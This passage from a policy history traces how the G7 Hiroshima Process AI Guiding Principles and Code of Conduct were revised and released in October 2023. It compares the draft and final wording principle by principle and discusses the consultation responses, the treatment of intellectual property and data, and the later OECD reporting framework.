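Neither answer fully meets the Irish council's objection. The AI Act was still under negotiation in October 2023 and would apply only in the EU. People elsewhere would have to rely on whatever their national law already offered. The promised review could strengthen the principles later, but it gave nobody a right to complain in the meantime.

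The prospect of revision mattered most to people who had not yet been able to comment. In their November slides, Japanese officials placed the domestic public comment after the leaders' statement of 30 October. They planned to use the results in the broader principles for all AI actors, which ministers were due to settle in December. The comment therefore came too late for the Japanese public to influence the developers' principles, which the leaders had already published.

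The American software industry group BSA also commented after publication. Its *Comments on the Group of Seven Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles* (2023), dated 9 November, asked the G7 to delete the eleventh principle, because existing law covered the subject, and to remove a reference to independent external testing.

Japan's AI Strategy Council, which had discussed the first outline in August, did not meet between 8 September and 7 November. At the November meeting, one member said the principles hardly mentioned disinformation and suggested adding support for technology to counter it.

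## The final texts and the leaders' statement of 30 October 2023

In the ten days between the close of the European Commission's survey and the release of the final texts on 30 October, the negotiators revised the eleven draft principles and finished the Code of Conduct. They kept the subject and order of every principle, added qualifiers to several, and rewrote most of the principle on data. They put most of the practical detail in the code, which the public had never seen in draft.

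### The last ten days

The law firm Covington (2023) reported in its summary of the draft that G7 members intended to compile the code after the survey, but some draft of the code already existed by the Kyoto meeting of 9 October. Starting after the survey would have left ten days to write and negotiate eight pages.

Japan's own consultation may have begun in the same period. Japanese officials' November slides place it after the leaders' statement, but Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles for Organisations* (2023) reports that the Cabinet Office ran it from 24 October to 5 November.

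The German news service Table.Media gives the only public account of when the governments settled the text. Citing government circles, its article *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023) reported that they reached agreement while Volker Wissing, Germany's minister for digital affairs and transport, was visiting Washington and New York to coordinate AI policy with the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo’s Meeting with German Minister for Digital Policy* mentions no agreement. It says that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, "emphasized continued collaboration" on AI governance in the G7, after points about data transfers and cloud security. The two accounts are compatible, but neither shows that Wissing brokered the agreement. All the members had to consent, and they may have finished during his trip by coincidence.

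They had certainly finished by Sunday 29 October, when the Reuters article *G7 to agree AI code of conduct for companies* (Foo, 2023) reported on a G7 document containing the code. On Monday afternoon Iida, the working group's chair, gave an overview to a panel of Japanese experts, who discussed it. The minutes, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第25回）ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第21回）合同会議 議事要旨* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2023), do not record what anyone said.

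The leaders released the texts on 30 October 2023, ahead of Japan's August plan, which had scheduled the final results for November or December. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI the same day, and the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit opened two days later. The summit is a plausible reason for the early release, because it gave the G7 a chance to arrive with a common position. The leaders mentioned the summit in their statement but did not give it as a reason.

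The texts look hurried. The final Guiding Principles still include the draft's promise to "elaborate an international code of conduct", although the G7 published the code alongside them. The code also has several garbled phrases that a final proofreading would have caught.

### What the leaders' statement does

The G7 leaders "welcome" the two texts in a three-paragraph statement (G7, 2023). The choice of verb has no legal effect, but "welcome" is weaker than "adopt" or "endorse", which the ministers had used in September for their four strands of work. A week later, Suzuki, Japan's communications minister, also said that officials had compiled the texts and the leaders had then welcomed them. The European Commission instead called the result an "agreement by G7 leaders".

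The leaders also called on developers to commit to applying the code, but set out no procedure for making that commitment and named no company that had agreed. Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) noted that governments were trying to persuade companies but had not released a list of signatories. The White House, by contrast, had named the participating companies when it announced its voluntary commitments in July.

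Both texts were to stay under review, with updates "as necessary" and further consultation, but the leaders set no date for a first review. They told ministers to complete a "Comprehensive Policy Framework" and write a plan for continuing the Hiroshima AI Process by the end of the year. They also told ministers to consult governments and other groups outside the G7, including in developing countries.

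The ministers issued the framework with their statement of 1 December. Habuka and Socol de la Osa list four elements in it, which match the four strands the ministers had endorsed in September. The leaders had therefore ordered the completion of an existing programme.

### Three versions of the principles

The table compares the ministers' September list with the October draft and the final text. Each September item is a single sentence, while the later versions give each principle a heading and an explanation. "Softened" marks a new qualifier or a weaker verb.

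| Principle | September list | October draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risks and testing | Safety measures before release | Added: the whole life cycle, internal and outside testing, traceability | "Robustness" replaced by "trustworthiness" |
| 2. Weaknesses after release | "Endeavor" to find and reduce them | Strengthened: no "endeavor". Added: incidents and misuse | Softened: "commensurate to the level of risk" |
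| 3. Public reporting | Capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Added: a transparency report for each significant release | Added: accountability as an aim. Softened: clarity for users "as appropriate and relevant" |
| 4. Information sharing | Among developers, governments, civil society and academia | Added: reporting of incidents, sharing with industry | Added: evaluation reports |
| 5. Risk management | Develop and disclose plans | Strengthened: "implement" them too | Softened: "where feasible" |
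| 6. Security | Cybersecurity and insider threats | Added: physical security, model weights | Added: datasets |
| 7. Labelling | Watermarks or other techniques | Added: an identifier of the model, but no user information | Softened: "where technically feasible"; user information now optional |
| 8. Research on risks | Societal, environmental and safety risks | Added: security. Dropped: environmental risks | Added: research on trust |
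| 9. Great challenges | Climate, health or education | Added: UN development goals, digital literacy | No change |
| 10. Technical standards | Development and alignment | Softened: adoption "where appropriate" | No change in substance |
| 11. Data | No item | Added: "data input controls and audits" | Softened: "measures and protections". Added: data quality and bias |

The drafters never merged or reordered items, so the October draft grew directly out of the September list, with one principle added at the end. Most of the growth happened between September and October, before the written consultations began. Later changes were smaller, and many gave developers more room. For example, under the draft's seventh principle, the data identifying content as AI-generated was not to include information about the user. In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations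 Developing Advanced AI System*, the data "need not include" such information, so a company may add it.

The introduction also changed, from covering "advanced AI systems, such as foundation models and generative AI" to covering "the most advanced" of them. The G7 still did not specify which systems those were.

Negotiators also repeatedly revised a sentence about systems that organisations should not develop or deploy. The G7's *International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems* (2023), which appears to be an earlier copy of the draft, refers to systems used to commit "human rights violations or abuses". The draft put out for consultation refers to systems that "violate human rights". The final version no longer mentions violations, but it still rules out "substantial risks" to human rights. It also applies to how an organisation develops or deploys a system,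 whereas the draft applied to the system itself.

The next paragraph of the draft included a reminder of states' duty under international law to "ensure" respect for human rights. The final principles have "promote" instead, but the code, issued the same day, still has "ensure". If the members had disagreed about the duty, they would presumably have changed both texts, so the difference was probably an editing slip.

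No published record links any of these changes to a consultation comment, and the governments published neither a reply to respondents nor an explanation of the revisions. Some changes resemble requests made in the consultation. The American trade association SIIA had wanted to exempt every product then on the market, and the phrase "the most advanced" moves slightly in that direction. SIIA had also doubted that anyone could reliably label AI-generated text, and "where technically feasible" partly addresses that concern. But the negotiators could have reached either phrase without reading SIIA's letter.

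Other requests failed. Davies had asked for a firm commitment to share information, but the G7 kept "work towards" in the fourth principle. He had also wanted labels and disclaimers to be the default, with any exceptions stated. The G7 kept the phrase he objected to, "where possible and appropriate", and added another qualifier elsewhere in the same principle. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had asked for a duty to withdraw systems whose risks the developer cannot control, but the G7 did not include one.

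### What the code adds

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has the same eleven headings as the principles, apart from a few words cut from the fifth. The code adds to the text below the headings, and it adds more to the first action than to any other.

Under the first principle, developers should test their systems, use both their own staff and independent outsiders, and reduce the risks they find. The code also covers when and how to do this. Developers should test in secure environments, at several points in a system's life and especially before release, and keep technical documentation up to date. They should pay attention to seven kinds of risk:

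- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- dangers to health and safety, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- societal risks, such as bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
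- chain reactions that could harm a whole city, community or field of activity

The first five follow the list of risks in the White House commitments, in the same order. The code also repeats an American caveat that cyber capabilities can be useful for defence. The ministers had left the list out in September, so the drafters went back to the American document, or to a text based on it. They added nuclear weapons, critical infrastructure, the training of other models and the last two items.

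The borrowing also explains an inconsistency in the code's wording. Most of the code lists what organisations "should" do, but in places they "commit" to doing things, and one sentence refers to "organizations making these commitments". That language suits a pledge by named companies better than advice from governments.

The list makes the first principle much easier to apply, because a developer can check whether it has tested for each risk. But the list doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. A company that finds its model somewhat useful to a weapons maker should take measures to reduce the risk, but has to judge for itself when the risk is low enough.

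The third action deals with transparency reports. The principle calls for "meaningful information" about each significant new release and leaves developers to decide what that means. The code gives four examples of what to include: details of safety evaluations, important limits on performance, an assessment of effects such as bias and loss of privacy, and the results of red-teaming. Much of this wording also comes from the American commitments, and it brings back fairness, which the ministers had omitted from their September list.

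This action also contains the clearest traces of European law. Developers should keep "technical documentation" and "instructions for use" current, and the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act uses both terms in its duties for providers of high-risk systems. The code therefore supports Malgieri and Kamath's remark about EU and US drafts better than the September list did, although these are only two standard terms, while the American material includes whole sentences.

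### Intellectual property and personal data

The eleventh principle changed more than any other after the consultation. In May the leaders had included intellectual property, but not privacy, in their list of topics, and in September the ministers had postponed both copyright and data protection.

The October draft contained the first actual provision, under the heading "Implement appropriate data input controls and audits". It covered personal data, works protected by intellectual property rights, and other data that could give a model harmful capabilities. Developers "should commit" to safeguards on the use of such data, particularly before and during training. They should also support "appropriate transparency" about training datasets and obey the law. The apparently earlier copy of the draft has the same text, so the members had probably settled it before they consulted anyone in writing.

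The final heading replaced "controls and audits" with "measures and protections for personal data and intellectual property". Unlike the old heading, the new one names what developers should protect. But it no longer mentions audits, which an outsider can ask to see, and almost any precaution could count as a "measure" or a "protection".

The text below the heading changed even more. It no longer mentions personal data, copyright or harmful capabilities. Instead, the G7 encourages developers to manage the quality of their data to reduce "harmful biases", the only reference to bias in the eleven principles. The sentences on transparency and obeying the law remained.

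The code restores part of what was cut from the principle. Developers are "encouraged" to put safeguards in place that respect privacy and intellectual property rights, "including copyright-protected content". The G7 also suggests training techniques that preserve privacy, and tests to ensure that a system does not reveal confidential data. On datasets, however, the code is weaker than the principle it is meant to expand. The principle reads "appropriate transparency of training datasets should also be supported". In the code, transparency is only one of the measures that developers "could" take, and the wording on transparency does not mention datasets.

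Neither text would therefore do much to help an author find out whether a company had trained a model on her books. She could point to a general call for transparency and to her country's copyright law. The result suited governments whose copyright laws differed and was closer to what SIIA had asked for than to what the American union federation had supported.

### Gaps that readers found

Neither text set up any monitoring, but in both the G7 promised to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms" later with the OECD, GPAI and others. On 7 November, Japan's AI Strategy Council discussed how to get companies to follow Japan's own planned guidelines. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, one member supported making companies' governance more visible but warned against relying too much on certificates and audits. The member said that companies with a Japanese privacy certificate had recently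 had incidents, that auditors might struggle to assess bias, and that a system that keeps learning can change after an audit. Another member doubted that the local branches of foreign companies could fully answer questions about transparency, since their head offices make many of the decisions, and thought that legislation might be necessary.

The council member who complained about disinformation at the same meeting was right that the word does not appear in the principles, but accepted that the G7 was handling the subject separately. The code partly addresses the complaint by including disinformation among the risks to test for and the subjects for research. In December, ministers repeated the eleven headings in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* and added a twelfth principle on responsible use, which gives disinformation as an example of a risk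 that people should learn about. The council member had asked for support for technology to counter disinformation.

In *The Gender Code*, Cupać (2025) searched the main international documents on AI for references to gender and found none in the Guiding Principles or the code. She also notes that the code does not call for diverse development teams. In her reading, both texts still cover gender indirectly through general terms such as fairness and non-discrimination. Using general terms is reasonable in documents that rarely single out any group. A reference to gender would still have fitted, since the G7 presented both texts as building on the OECD's AI principles, which mention gender inequality, and the code specifically mentions children.

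As of 2026, there is no sign that the G7 has revised either text as the leaders promised. A February 2026 progress report from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists new participants but no new version. Japan's guidelines for AI businesses still include the code as an annex, according to *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026), a summary by the same ministry and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The G7 at least partly kept its promise on monitoring. In July 2024 the OECD opened a consultation on how to apply the code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on the application of Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* (2024), and in February 2025 it launched a reporting framework. Companies that choose to take part describe how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. By February 2026, 25 organisations had joined. Readers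 can compare the answers, but the framework includes no independent check on whether they are true.
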